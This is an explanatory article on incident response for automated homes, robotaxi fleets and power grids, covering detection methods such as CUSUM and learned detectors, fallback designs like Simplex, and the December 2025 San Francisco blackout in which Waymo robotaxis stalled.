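# Incident response for automated homes, buildings and city services: detection, explanation, rollback and lasting repair

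## What counts as an incident when automation controls physical things

Incident response is how an organisation notices a fault in a system it runs, limits the damage, finds the cause and fixes the system. The practice developed for office computing, where a fault mostly damages data and services. Automation now also runs driverless taxis, the heating in blocks of flats, and the switches and generators of power grids, and faults in these systems can leave people cold, injured or stranded. Much of the office practice also works for these systems, but parts of it do harm when a physical process is running.

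### The basic terms

A cyber-physical system is software that senses and acts on the physical world. In a guest lecture at the Technical University of Darmstadt, *Cyber Incident Strategy for the Process Industry*, Koelemij (2026) describes a loop in which sensors measure a process, controllers calculate actions, actuators such as valves and motors change the physical state, and people supervise the result.

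Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. The term comes from factories and utilities, but it also covers systems in ordinary buildings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists building management systems, fire controls and door-access systems as examples, in a definition reprinted in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

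The operator is the organisation that runs the system day to day. A separate vendor often built the system, so the operator may have to handle an incident without the source code. (Industrial guides also use "operator" for the person at the control panel.) A resident is anyone who lives with the system's effects, whether or not they chose or own it.

An incident is an event in which the automation harms, endangers or obstructs people, or departs from its intended function. A heating control that endangers a tenant while following its program exactly counts as an incident, and so does a grid relay that trips for no good reason but hurts no one.

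| Term | Home | Vehicle fleet | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-physical system | Heating control for a block of flats | Robotaxi | Relay that opens a circuit breaker when voltage or current leaves its limits |
| Operational technology | Boiler controller, room sensors and the network between them | On-board driving computers, charging controls at the depot | Control-room computers and substation controllers |
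| Operator | Housing association | Robotaxi company | Transmission company |
| Resident | Tenant | Passenger, or a cyclist on the same street | Household or hospital on the line |
| Incident | Two flats fall to 14 °C on a winter night | Cars stop in the road, as robotaxis did in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 | Generators disconnect one after another, as in the Iberian blackout of April 2025 |

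### Four sources of misbehaviour

Automation can misbehave for four reasons: the code has a defect, the code is correct but serves the wrong goal or rule, the system meets conditions its designers did not foresee, or someone is attacking it.

Incident researchers often use broader categories. In slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, Sean McGregor separated unintentional accidents and malfunctions from security incidents, in which the AI system is the target, and from deliberate misuse. These categories work for counting incidents but are too broad for repairing them, because a bug, a bad rule and an unforeseen cold spell all fall in the first group and each needs a different remedy.

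Consider an invented block of ten flats with one central heating controller. At three o'clock on a January morning two north-facing flats are at 14 °C. The other eight are at 19 °C, and the housing association's dashboard shows no alarm. Any of the following could be true:

- An update last week introduced a bug that drops two flats from the list of valves to open.
- The code has no bug. Its rule is to burn as little gas as possible while the average temperature stays at 18 °C or above, and the average is (8 × 19 + 2 × 14) / 10 = 18.0 °C. The controller satisfies the rule, and the rule is wrong.
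- The installer tuned the valves for nights down to −5 °C. Tonight it is −15 °C with a north wind, and the exposed flats lose heat faster than their radiators supply it.
- Someone with a former installer's password has turned the two flats down and frozen their displayed readings at 19 °C.

In every case, the tenants and the duty manager see two cold flats and a dashboard showing no alerts, but the remedies have little in common. Restoring last month's software fixes the bug. It doesn't fix the averaging rule if last month's version had the same rule, it doesn't help with the wind, and it stops the intruder only until the next login. Causes also combine. The averaging rule may do no harm all autumn, then leave the flats cold in the first hard frost.

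Koelemij makes the same point about industrial plants. An attack can look like a technical failure, a communication problem or an ordinary process upset, and an attacker who uses valid credentials and makes slow changes may never set off a security alert. He therefore wants staff to treat malicious interference as a possible cause until they have confirmed another. He does not ask them to assume an attack, and he accepts that production can continue despite an unexplained anomaly. His readers run high-hazard plants, where a missed attack can kill. A housing association with two cold flats can reasonably start by checking the valves and the last update, as long as someone also checks the login records.

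### The response cycle

Response runs through seven steps: detect, contain, find the cause, explain, roll back, repair and learn.

In the block of flats, detection might be an alarm or a tenant's phone call. Containment means bringing the system to a safe state, a condition it can hold without causing harm while people work on the fault. Here that means keeping the heating on under plain thermostats, because switching the system off would make matters worse. The operator then looks for the cause and tells the tenants what happened. Rollback returns software, settings or a learned model to an earlier version. It cannot warm a flat that has already gone cold, so the operator also needs a compensating action, such as delivering electric heaters that night. Repair changes the system so the fault does not return. Learning means adding the lesson to the playbook (the written procedure for that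 kind of incident) and to the tests for the next upgrade.

In practice, the steps don't always happen in order. Tenants need an update long before anyone knows the cause, and a team that finds new evidence may have to contain the fault again.

*Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (Powell, Pease and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST guide (SP 1800-41), simulates attacks on a small laboratory production line with a conveyor and a robot. In one, a worker unknowingly loads an infected file from a USB stick, and an attacker's message appears on the supervisory screen. The line can still run automatically, but staff can no longer start or stop it from that screen. A worker on rounds sees the message and calls the reporting hotline. Managers judge the severity moderate, and the response plan already authorises a shutdown at that level.

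Here, "shutdown" means that the conveyor stops but every computer stays powered, so investigators can still collect evidence from the machines. The team pulls the cable linking the production and office networks and unplugs the affected screen. It then traces the file through logs that the factory had set up beforehand. Before the next round of isolation, a Safety Officer checks whether the steps could endanger anyone and clears them. Production later restarts with the office network still disconnected.

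The example makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because a conveyor has an easy safe state, which is to stop. A grid that feeds a hospital cannot safely stop, and neither can the heating in January.

### Why isolate, wipe and restore can do harm

The standard way to handle a compromised office computer is to disconnect it, erase it and restore it from a backup. This is sound because an office computer can sit idle. Shutting down a payroll server, for example, only delays the payroll.

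A physical process continues when the computer controlling it is offline. Suppose the housing association suspects an intruder and takes the heating controller offline for two days to rebuild it, leaving the boiler off. It is −10 °C outside and the flats start at 19 °C. Assume the building has a time constant of 40 hours, meaning that the gap between indoor and outdoor temperature shrinks to about 37 per cent of its starting size in that time. After *t* hours the indoor temperature is −10 + 29 × e^(−t/40) °C. It falls below 12 °C after about 11 hours and reaches freezing after about 43, so the pipes may have burst before the controller is rebuilt.

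Koelemij lists the ways in which each office habit can go wrong in a running plant:

- Isolating a network segment can cut the path that shows staff what the process is doing.
- Rebooting a controller can remove control just when the process has little room for error.
- Silencing alarms to reduce noise can silence one that people still need.
- Restoring an old configuration can load settings that no longer match the plant.
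- Forcing a shutdown without knowing the current conditions can itself be the dangerous act.

He judges any step by whether it lowers the total risk, which includes danger to the process, people and the environment as well as cyber risk. The fastest way to shut out an attacker may not lower that total.

A control system restored from backup can run but still be unsafe to use. SC Media's *What OT Resilience Actually Controls* describes a hypothetical water treatment works that recovers from ransomware using an ordinary IT backup. The control software starts, but it shows default screens instead of the custom displays staff use to monitor chlorine levels and pumps. Nobody can safely treat water with the system, even though it has recovered by office standards.

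*Respond Recover*, from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), ranks availability ahead of confidentiality and integrity, the other classic aims of computer security. It also puts protecting people's safety and health ahead of restoring computers or operations.

None of this rules out isolation. It means that the operator has to build the ability to isolate in advance, and to build it so that the service keeps running. That is the aim of the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), joint guidance from July 2026. Its example is a fictitious electricity transmission company that cuts connections in five stages:

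1. Block remote workers from the OT.
2. Block remote access from inside the company's own premises.
3. Cut all links between the OT and other company systems.
4. Cut the less important links to other OT networks.
5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

At each stage, people must do by hand what linked systems used to do. Hidden dependencies are the main hazard. A control network may rely on the office network for its clock signal, logins or backups, and fail when the two are disconnected. The Australian Signals Directorate wants operators to remove such dependencies and to test the isolation of all vital systems, because testing one system alone can miss some of them. It also concedes that full physical isolation may be impractical where operations depend on the internet or on scattered sites. A robotaxi fleet that takes advice from remote staff seems to fit that exception.

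### What official guidance asks

The main official text on AI in these settings is a set of principles that nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published on 3 December 2025. The principles mainly cover machine learning, language models and AI agents, though the agencies note that the advice can also apply to older rule-based automation. Four of the agencies' requests directly concern incidents.

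They ask operators to record a known good state, or thresholds for safe behaviour, so staff can tell when to restore the system from a backup. For the flats, this record would include the correct software version, valve settings and target temperatures.

They also want a timestamped log of the AI's inputs and outputs, recorded under an identity separate from those of human users and other machines. The housing association could then see whether the controller or a person had turned the two flats down.

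Operators should set thresholds for handing control back to a non-AI system when the AI's performance or safety falls too low. The association might decide that plain thermostats take over if any flat stays below 16 °C for an hour. A threshold on the physical result works before anyone knows the cause. In the example, it would catch the effects of the bug, the averaging rule and the cold wind. It would miss the intruder who froze the readings at 19 °C. A separate thermometer could reveal this, and the agencies recommend alternative sensors as a check on AI output.

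Finally, response plans and safety procedures should cover the new ways the AI can fail and how to bypass or replace it. The same agencies warn that staff who rely on AI lose the manual skills they would need when it fails, so a plan that falls back on manual control depends on staff who still practise it. The agencies also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

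NIST's manufacturing guide is more practical, with step-by-step responses to three simulated attacks. Powell and colleagues released it as an initial public draft on 21 May 2026 and took comments until 8 July. No final version had appeared by early December.

### What the guidance leaves to the operator

The December 2025 principles are voluntary and set no general thresholds. Operators decide how cold is too cold, or how many wrong outputs are too many. They also define the safe state, since CISA and its partners observe that it differs by sector. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise tells operators to define in advance what triggers each stage of isolation, but doesn't propose any triggers.

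Powell and colleagues assume that the factory already has a response plan, an impact analysis and approval from the system's owner, which a small operator is least likely to have. They also don't cover communications in detail. In their USB scenario the messages go to employees, CISA and the police. That is reasonable for a factory, but a housing association or a robotaxi company has to work out for itself what to tell residents.

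The largest gap concerns incidents without an attacker. All three of NIST's manufacturing scenarios are attacks, and its general incident guide, SP 800-61, is for cybersecurity incidents, as Nelson (2026) points out in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. Of the four explanations for the cold flats, only the intruder clearly falls within the guide's scope. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to revise SP 800-61 to account for AI. It is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. It has set no deadline for either part.

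## Detecting that an automation is misbehaving

A monitor that detects only intruders would miss three of the four possible causes of the cold flats, so the operator also has to check the physical process. The simplest check compares a reading with a fixed limit, and more sensitive methods compare it with a prediction. Operators learn of some faults only when a resident calls.

### Fixed limits and physical invariants

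A fixed limit raises an alarm when a reading leaves a set range, for example when a flat falls below 16 °C. It needs no training data, and anyone can see afterwards why the alarm went off. However, the right limit is hard to choose. A flat that should be at 19 °C can lose three degrees without raising an alarm if the limit is 16 °C, but raising the limit to 18.5 °C would set off the alarm whenever a tenant airs the bedroom.

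A physical invariant is a relation between readings that must hold while the equipment works. For example, if a radiator valve is open and the boiler is pumping hot water through it, the pipe leaving the radiator must warm up. If the pipe stays cold, the valve is stuck or one of the readings is wrong. Invariants can also expose forged data. A sensitive thermometer that shows exactly 19.0 °C for six hours, while the valve moves and the night gets colder, is probably not measuring the room.

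Researchers have tested invariant-based detectors on Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a six-stage test plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) reports that the detectors raised no false alarms while the plant ran normally. The researchers warn that false alarms could still occur, and will stay rare only if the invariants cover all of the plant's behaviour. A few motorised valves also failed occasionally without being attacked, and the detectors could not distinguish these failures from attacks. This is tolerable when detecting problems, because a faulty valve needs attention whatever the cause.

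### Residuals and the CUSUM rule

A residual is the difference between a predicted reading and the measured one. For a flat's indoor temperature, the prediction might come from the outdoor temperature and the valve position. The simplest test raises an alarm when a single residual exceeds a threshold. This works for sudden faults, but if a flat stays slightly too cold all night, its residuals may never exceed the threshold.

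The CUSUM (cumulative sum) rule adds the residuals up. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives it as:

*S*(0) = 0, and *S*(*k* + 1) = max(0, *S*(*k*) + *r*(*k*) − δ)

Here *r*(*k*) is the residual at step *k*. The rule subtracts the slack δ at every step so that ordinary noise does not accumulate. When *S* exceeds a threshold γ, the detector raises an alarm and resets *S* to zero.

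The example below uses invented hourly readings from one flat, with δ = 0.3 and γ = 1.5. The residual is the prediction minus the measurement, so the sum grows only when the flat is colder than predicted.

| Hour | Predicted (°C) | Measured (°C) | Residual | Running sum *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0 | 18.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 19.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 19.0 | 18.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 19.0 | 18.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
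| 5 | 19.0 | 18.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 19.0 | 18.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 19.0 | 18.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 19.0 | 18.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 (alarm) |

The fifth cold reading triggers the alarm. A 16 °C limit would not have triggered it, and neither would a limit of 1.0 °C on single residuals.

Engineers choose the slack and threshold using the average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. Documentation from SAS, a maker of statistical software, recommends a long run while the process is on target and a short one once it has shifted. These aims conflict because lowering the threshold shortens both runs. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) states that the false-alarm rate in a healthy system is one divided by the average run length. With hourly readings, a run length of 1,000 therefore means one false alarm about every six weeks in a single flat, or about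 every four days across ten flats. SigmaXL's *CUSUM ARL*, documentation for a statistics tool, starts from a slack of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, both measured in standard deviations of the normal noise. That slack suits a shift of one standard deviation.

The slack also hides small, persistent faults. A flat that is always 0.3 °C too cold adds nothing to the sum in the example, however long the fault lasts. An attacker who knows the settings can stay inside that margin without raising an alarm. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) examines how such "zero-alarm attacks" affect the physical system.

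### Learned detectors

In a large plant, engineers may not be able to write down a good prediction for every sensor. They can instead build a learned detector by training a neural network on records of normal operation to predict or reconstruct the readings. The detector combines the network's errors on new readings into a single anomaly score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. It needs no examples of faults, which are rare and seldom cover all the ways a system can fail.

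Learned detectors can also notice unusual combinations of readings. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) points out that a system can be faulty while every sensor reads within its normal range. A boiler at full power is normal in January and an outdoor temperature of 15 °C is normal in May, but the two together suggest a leak or several open windows.

SWaT is a common test for these detectors. Its best-known recording covers seven days of normal operation and four days in which researchers launched 36 attacks. Most papers report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of attack readings flagged) are high.

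Detection scores published in 2026 vary widely. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) claims an F1 of about 0.98 using only ten input signals, compared with 0.88 and 0.94 for two earlier systems. *PhaseNet++* (Bommireddy, Bandaru and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.91 for a detector that tracks timing relations between sensors, such as the delay between a pump starting and the flow rising.

On the SWaT water-treatment testbed, the baseline detector in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) had an initial F1 score of only 0.27. Its precision was 0.16, so about five in six of its alarms were false. Between the normal and the attack recordings, the plant's chemical analysers had drifted by up to 18 times their usual spread because reagents ran low and probes became dirty. A numerical error in the scaling of six signals worsened the results. Excluding the analysers and correcting the scaling raised F1 to 0.756.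 CISA and its partners list model drift among the risks of AI in operational technology. Here the plant's readings drifted away from the model, but the false alarms look the same to the person on duty.

### Why published scores can mislead

Many SWaT papers use a scoring method called point adjustment, which gives a detector credit for a whole attack if it flags any reading during that attack. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) gives an example in which an anomaly lasts seven steps and the detector flags one. Point adjustment raises recall in this example from 1/7, or 14 per cent, to 100 per cent.

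In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021), Kim, Choi and colleagues showed that random anomaly scores earned an F1 of 0.969 on SWaT with point adjustment and 0.216 without it. Guessing scores well because point adjustment counts a whole attack as detected if the detector flags any reading in it. Suppose a detector flags 1 per cent of readings at random and each attack lasts 500 readings. The chance of flagging at least one reading in an attack is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3 per cent, so the detector gets credit for nearly every attack, while its false alarms cover only 1 per cent of normal readings. If attacks make up 12 per cent of the recording, the adjusted F1 is about 0.96.

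Researchers still use point adjustment despite the criticism. *DARTs* (December 2025) applies it to all its results, though Bommireddy and colleagues do not use it. The choice of alarm threshold can also raise scores. *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) searches for the threshold that gives the highest F1. A housing association could not do that, because it has no set of labelled faults to search with.

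Newer scoring methods help if researchers report the results honestly. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) fed random scores to the methods that replaced point adjustment, using six datasets, none of them SWaT. On the main collection of 250 recordings, a single random attempt rarely came close to the best real detector. But some methods failed when Lyu kept the best of several attempts. Under one method, the best of three came within 10 per cent of the best real detector on a quarter of the recordings. Methods based on precision and recall held up much better.

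Apartsin and Aperstein avoid these problems by not using point adjustment and by averaging five training runs. Their detector ranks a random attack reading above a random normal one 99.3 per cent of the time on SWaT. But they note that a simple rule on one sensor catches most anomalies in such datasets. On HAI, another industrial test system, the detector ranks the pair correctly 94.9 per cent of the time overall and 84.9 per cent of the time for anomalies that simple rules miss.

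A detector that ranks attacks above normal readings can still produce useless alarms. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) converted the stored outputs of five detectors to a common type of score and set each threshold so that only 1 per cent of normal training readings exceeded it. On the SWaT test recording, four of the detectors flagged 78 to 80 per cent of normal readings, while the fifth, GeCo, flagged 1.3 per cent.

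One of the four detectors performed poorly mainly because of its threshold. When Shi and colleagues let the threshold adjust to recent readings, false alarms fell to 3.3 per cent of normal readings, and the detector still flagged 71 per cent of attack readings. But adapting to recent data can also make detection worse. In another test, they scored each reading against an earlier 12-hour window. Three detectors got worse on SWaT because the window came to include a ten-hour attack, which then counted as normal. A flat that has been cold since yesterday could drop off the alarm list in the same way.

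### Why most alarms can be false

The false-alarm rate is the share of checks on a healthy system that raise an alarm. *Multi-Condition Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems* (2024) gives it as FP / (FP + TN), where FP is the number of false alarms and TN is the number of checks on a healthy system that raise no alarm. Even when the rate is low, false alarms can far outnumber real ones if faults are rare.

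A company that checks 1,000 homes every hour makes 168,000 checks a week. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, it gets 168 false alarms a week. If one real fault occurs that week and the detector catches it, one alarm in 169 is real, or 0.6 per cent. At a false-alarm rate of 3.3 per cent, the company would get more than 5,500 false alarms a week.

This problem doesn't show up in SWaT because attacks are so common in it. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) counts 54,621 attack readings among 449,919, or 12.14 per cent. With that share of attacks, more than 99 per cent of alarms would be correct for a detector with perfect recall and the same 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate.

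A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a separate thermometer confirms 90 per cent of real faults and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of false alarms. The company could also use a persistence rule, which waits until three hourly checks in a row have failed. False alarms can persist too, since a window left open at nine o'clock is often still open at ten. If they were independent from hour to hour, the rule would remove practically all of them. The table is instead based on the assumptions that half of all false alarms continue into the next hour and that the real fault lasts through all three checks.

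| Rule | False alarms a week | Real faults caught a week | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hourly check | 168 | 1 | 0.6% |
| Check plus separate thermometer | 1.7 | 0.9 | 35% |
| Three failed checks in a row | 21 | 1 | 4.5% |
| Both rules together | 0.2 | 0.9 | 81% |

The thermometer helps less if its errors are not independent of the other instrument's. If half of the false alarms come from something that affects both, such as a cold draught past the wall where they hang, about 85 false alarms remain and only 1 per cent of alarms are real. The persistence rule also delays the alarm. In two extra hours, the unheated block from the earlier example cools by about 1.4 °C. Most tenants can tolerate that, but the same delay would be too long for a carbon monoxide alarm or a robotaxi.

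In buildings, false alarms and missed faults both waste energy. *Choosing an energy-efficient software architecture for building system diagnostic support* (2026) models each kind of waste as a fraction of the energy used for heating, ventilation and cooling. Because this is a model rather than a field study, each operator has to supply its own rates.

Take a building that uses 100,000 kWh a year for heating, where faults would waste 15,000 kWh if nobody found them. A detector that finds 80 per cent of the faults leaves 3,000 kWh of waste. Suppose the model also adds a penalty for false positives, equal to the annual false-positive rate multiplied by 5 per cent of the heating energy. At a rate of 10 per cent, the penalty is 500 kWh, for a total of 3,500 kWh. A more sensitive setting that finds 90 per cent of the faults, with twice the false-positive rate, lowers the total to 2,500 kWh.

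The sensitive setting is better on energy alone. But if the extra false alarms lead the caretaker to ignore half of all alarms, only 45 per cent of the faults get attention and the rest waste 8,250 kWh. An operator that tunes a detector should therefore also track how many alarms its staff follow up.

### Comparing event rates before and after a release

A new software version can make a whole fleet perform slightly worse without any one device crossing a limit. The operator can detect this by comparing the number of events per unit of use before and after the release.

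Suppose a robotaxi company counts hard braking. Its cars braked hard 40 times in 200,000 km under the old version and 9 times in the first 30,000 km under the new one, compared with 6 expected at the old rate. The rate has risen by half, but chance alone would produce 9 or more events about 15 per cent of the time (if the events are independent and the old rate is exact). If the higher rate continues to 120,000 km, the cars will have braked hard 36 times, compared with 24 expected, and chance alone would produce 36 or more events only about 1 per cent of the time.

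Waiting for the stronger evidence means about nine more hard stops in traffic. The company might accept that many hard stops but not that many collisions. Serious collisions are also too rare to compare quickly, so the company has to track more common events and assume that they rise and fall with serious collisions.

Weather can also distort a before-and-after comparison. If the release coincides with the first icy week, hard braking will increase even if the new software works properly. A fairer comparison uses cars that still run the old version in the same city and the same week. Even then, a first week without problems doesn't prove that the release is sound, because some faults appear only later.

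### Reports from outside

All the methods so far depend on the operator's own data. An intruder who makes a heating system report unchanging readings can defeat most of them, but a tenant can still notice the problem by checking her own thermometer. Fire crews can report a robotaxi that blocks their way. Cameras outside a fleet can record what its monitoring missed, as school bus cameras did before one robotaxi recall.

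The operator's staff can match such a report with the logs only if it gives the place, the time and some way to identify the device. Emergency services need a phone number that someone answers at night.

Complaints are more informative when the operator groups them by block. Suppose the 1,000 homes are in 100 blocks of ten, and tenants normally make ten heating complaints a week in total. That averages 0.1 complaints per block per week. By chance alone, some block would have two or more complaints in a week about once a fortnight, and three or more only about once in 15 months. So three complaints from one block in a week justify a visit even if every sensor looks normal. They are weaker evidence during a cold snap, because many tenants complain at once for the same reason.

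### When the automation follows its program exactly

The controller with the averaging rule raises no alarm for the two cold flats because the average temperature meets its target. A residual detector that uses the valve position also finds no fault, since it predicts a cold room when the valve is nearly closed. A learned detector trained on last winter's data under the same rule treats two cold flats as normal. These checks compare the system with its program or its past behaviour, not with what the tenants want. A separate minimum temperature for each flat would catch the problem, but someone would first have to decide that every flat matters, not just the average.

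Home automation can go wrong when several rules interact. A trigger-action rule has the form "if this happens, do that". *Proactive Detection of Physical Inter-rule Vulnerabilities in IoT Services* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one rule turns on a humidifier and the added moisture triggers another rule that turns on a dehumidifier. Both devices work correctly, but together they waste electricity all day. In another example, a heater comes on below 20 °C and a window opens above 25 °C, so an intruder who controls only the heater can open the window by heating the room past 25 °C.

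Huang and colleagues look for such clashes in the written descriptions of rules, before anyone installs them. They found 99 possible clashes in 60 official apps for SmartThings, a home automation platform. The count is uncertain because they used ChatGPT-4 to work out which physical quantities each app affects. It was right for 93 per cent of the apps when they left out the effects of doors and windows, and for 83 per cent with those effects included. The method also doesn't identify which automations residents object to, since a resident may be happy to run a heater with the window open or may dislike a rule that clashes with nothing.

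Residents' behavior shows what they want, and manual overrides show it most directly. If a tenant turns the heating up at ten o'clock every night, the schedule is probably wrong for that tenant. A single override may only mean that a guest is staying, so the operator should look for repeated overrides in the same direction.

It should also look at each home separately. Suppose the tenants of the two cold flats press the "boost" button six nights a week, and those in the other eight press it once a month. The block's average is about 1.4 presses per flat per week, which looks harmless. A dashboard that shows only this average hides the two flats, just as the controller's rule does.

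Complaints, unlike overrides, include the reason, but they come late and only from people willing to complain. A tenant who fears a rent dispute may buy an electric heater instead of complaining, leaving a rise in night-time electricity use as the only sign of the problem.

When tenants give up on the automatic schedule and disable it, they stop overriding it, so a chart of overrides appears to show an improvement. The operator therefore needs to count how many homes still use the schedule and ask the tenants who disabled it why they did.

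## Keeping people safe while the fault is still present

An operator that has confirmed a fault usually doesn't know the cause yet. Finding it can take days, but the residents of the two cold flats need heat tonight. In the meantime, the operator has to decide how much of the automation to leave running.

### Five choices before the cause is known

| Choice | Block of flats | Robotaxi fleet | What it depends on |
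|---|---|---|---|
| Continue under watch | Leave the controller running and send someone to check the two flats every hour | Keep driving while staff review every hard stop | A watcher who can act in time |
| Restrict where or when the system runs | Let the controller run only the eight warm flats | Keep cars off freeways or out of heavy rain | Knowing where or when the fault appears |
| Switch to a fallback | Use a plain thermostat in each flat | Pull over and park by a simple routine | A fallback that copes with tonight's conditions |
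| Hand over to people | The caretaker sets the valves by hand | Remote staff or field crews make the decisions | Enough trained people |
| Stop | Turn off the boiler | Take no new passengers and bring the cars in | A safe state that the system can reach |

A good choice works whichever of the possible causes turns out to be right. Plain thermostats would help if the flats are cold because of a bug or the averaging rule, and also if an intruder is responsible, as long as the thermostats take no commands from the network. They would not be enough if the cause is the north wind, so tenants exposed to it would need electric heaters as well. Leaving the system running under supervision is risky if whoever is watching it relies only on the dashboard.

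The operator also has to consider the cost of acting on a false alarm. If acting costs *C* and prevents harm worth *H* when the fault is real, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a real fault exceeds *C*/*H*. Suppose running on thermostats uses an extra £5 of gas overnight, and a real fault left until morning costs £500. The threshold is then 1 per cent. In the earlier example of 1,000 homes, 0.6 per cent of single failed checks came from real faults, which is just below the threshold. When a separate thermometer confirmed the failure, the share was 35 per cent, well above it.

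By the same arithmetic, an operator can take cheap, reversible steps on weak evidence but needs better evidence for expensive ones. The arithmetic works less well when the harm is an injury, because people disagree about what value to give *H*.

### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha worked out a way to automate the switch to a fallback, which he described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). His Simplex architecture has three parts:

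- An untrusted controller does the work in normal conditions. It performs well but is too complex for engineers to verify fully.
- A trusted controller performs less well but is simple enough to verify.
- A switching rule monitors the physical state and gives control to the trusted controller when necessary.

The untrusted controller can contain any bug, because safety depends on the other two parts. One of Sha's examples is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747.

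The switching rule must switch to the trusted controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. Engineers define a safe set of all acceptable states and a smaller recovery region of states from which the trusted controller can keep the system inside the safe set. At each check, the rule computes which states the system could reach before the next check. If any of them lies outside the recovery region, the rule switches to the trusted controller immediately.

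For the flats, let the safe set be 16 °C and above and the trusted controller be a thermostat. The system checks the temperature once an hour, and a cold radiator takes another hour to deliver heat, so a flat can cool for two hours after a check. If it is −10 °C outside and the time constant is 40 hours, as before, a flat at temperature *T* falls to −10 + (*T* + 10) × e^(−2/40) in that time. This equals 16 °C when *T* is 17.3 °C, so the rule has to switch to the thermostat at that temperature. A rule that switches only after a flat has spent an hour below 16 °C acts too late to keep it in the safe set. Checking every five minutes would lower the switching point to 16.7 °C and let the main controller run for longer. On the windy night there is no recovery region, so no switching point would work.

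When a car meets a flooded road, the trusted controller might brake to a halt. At 40 mph (17.9 metres per second), with half a second's delay and braking of 4 m/s² on a wet surface, the car needs about 49 metres to stop. At 65 mph it needs about 120 metres. If the sensors recognise deep water from 60 metres away, only the slower car can stop in time. A lower speed limit therefore enlarges the recovery region, even without better software.

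Simplex has weaknesses. Its switching rule needs true readings, so it fails when readings are forged. The two controllers must not depend on the same failing part. Engineers also usually verify the trusted controller for a single device, but a fallback that is safe for one car can cause trouble when hundreds of cars use it at once.

### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

That Saturday, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went out across the area, where Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was running hundreds of cars.

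Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle halts and takes its turn. In some cases the car also asks remote assistance staff to confirm that it can cross, and waits for their answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes this check as a precaution from the company's early deployment that it was adapting to its larger fleet.

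The fullest timeline comes from Waymo (2026), in a filing of 30 January to the California Public Utilities Commission:

- **Noon:** The first signals go dark. For several hours, the cars cross them without notable problems.
- **3 PM:** Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power.
- **5 PM:** Confirmation requests rise far above their usual volume. Replies slow down, and some cars wait at dark intersections.
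- **5:55 PM:** Waymo suspends the service and speeds up its efforts to park the cars or bring them in.

A company spokesperson announced the suspension a little after 7 PM, according to Mission Local (2025). Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

Some cars stopped before the intersection with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle, where drivers had to swerve around them. Slow replies were probably not the only cause. One passenger told Transport Topics that crowds were crossing the street without signals and that he believed the car "just didn't know what to do". He spent about three minutes trying to reach customer support.

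At least three robotaxis directly hindered emergency crews, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo's hotline for emergency crews was also slow to answer, and in one case city staff waited almost an hour for a response. Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge in requests.

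In its filing, Waymo reported 1,593 stoppages between noon and 11 PM. The state defines a stoppage as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help, so a car that stalled at three intersections counts three times. SFCTA appears to have misread this figure when it reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The figure cannot refer to vehicles, because only 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area during those hours. City officials correctly cited nearly 1,600 stoppages, as reported by Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

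The count of 1,593 stoppages is also an imperfect measure of the trouble at dark signals, because it includes some stops in ordinary congestion and omits any that lasted less than two minutes. According to Waymo, the car eventually drove on by itself in more than 96 per cent of the stoppages. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the rest manually. SFCTA reports at least 63 manual retrievals, or 3.95 per cent of the total, which is consistent with Waymo's figure. Some of those cars were parked out of the way of traffic.

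### How a backlog grows

At a city hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote staff it has per car or how long stalled cars blocked traffic, so outsiders cannot reconstruct the real queue of cars waiting for remote help. A model with invented numbers shows how such a queue behaves.

Suppose a very large fleet of self-driving cars sends 120 requests a minute and the remote staff can answer 80. The backlog grows by 40 a minute, so after 30 minutes 1,200 requests are waiting. A car that sends a new request then stands in the road for 1,200 / 80 = 15 minutes before it gets an answer, even though staff are answering as fast as before.

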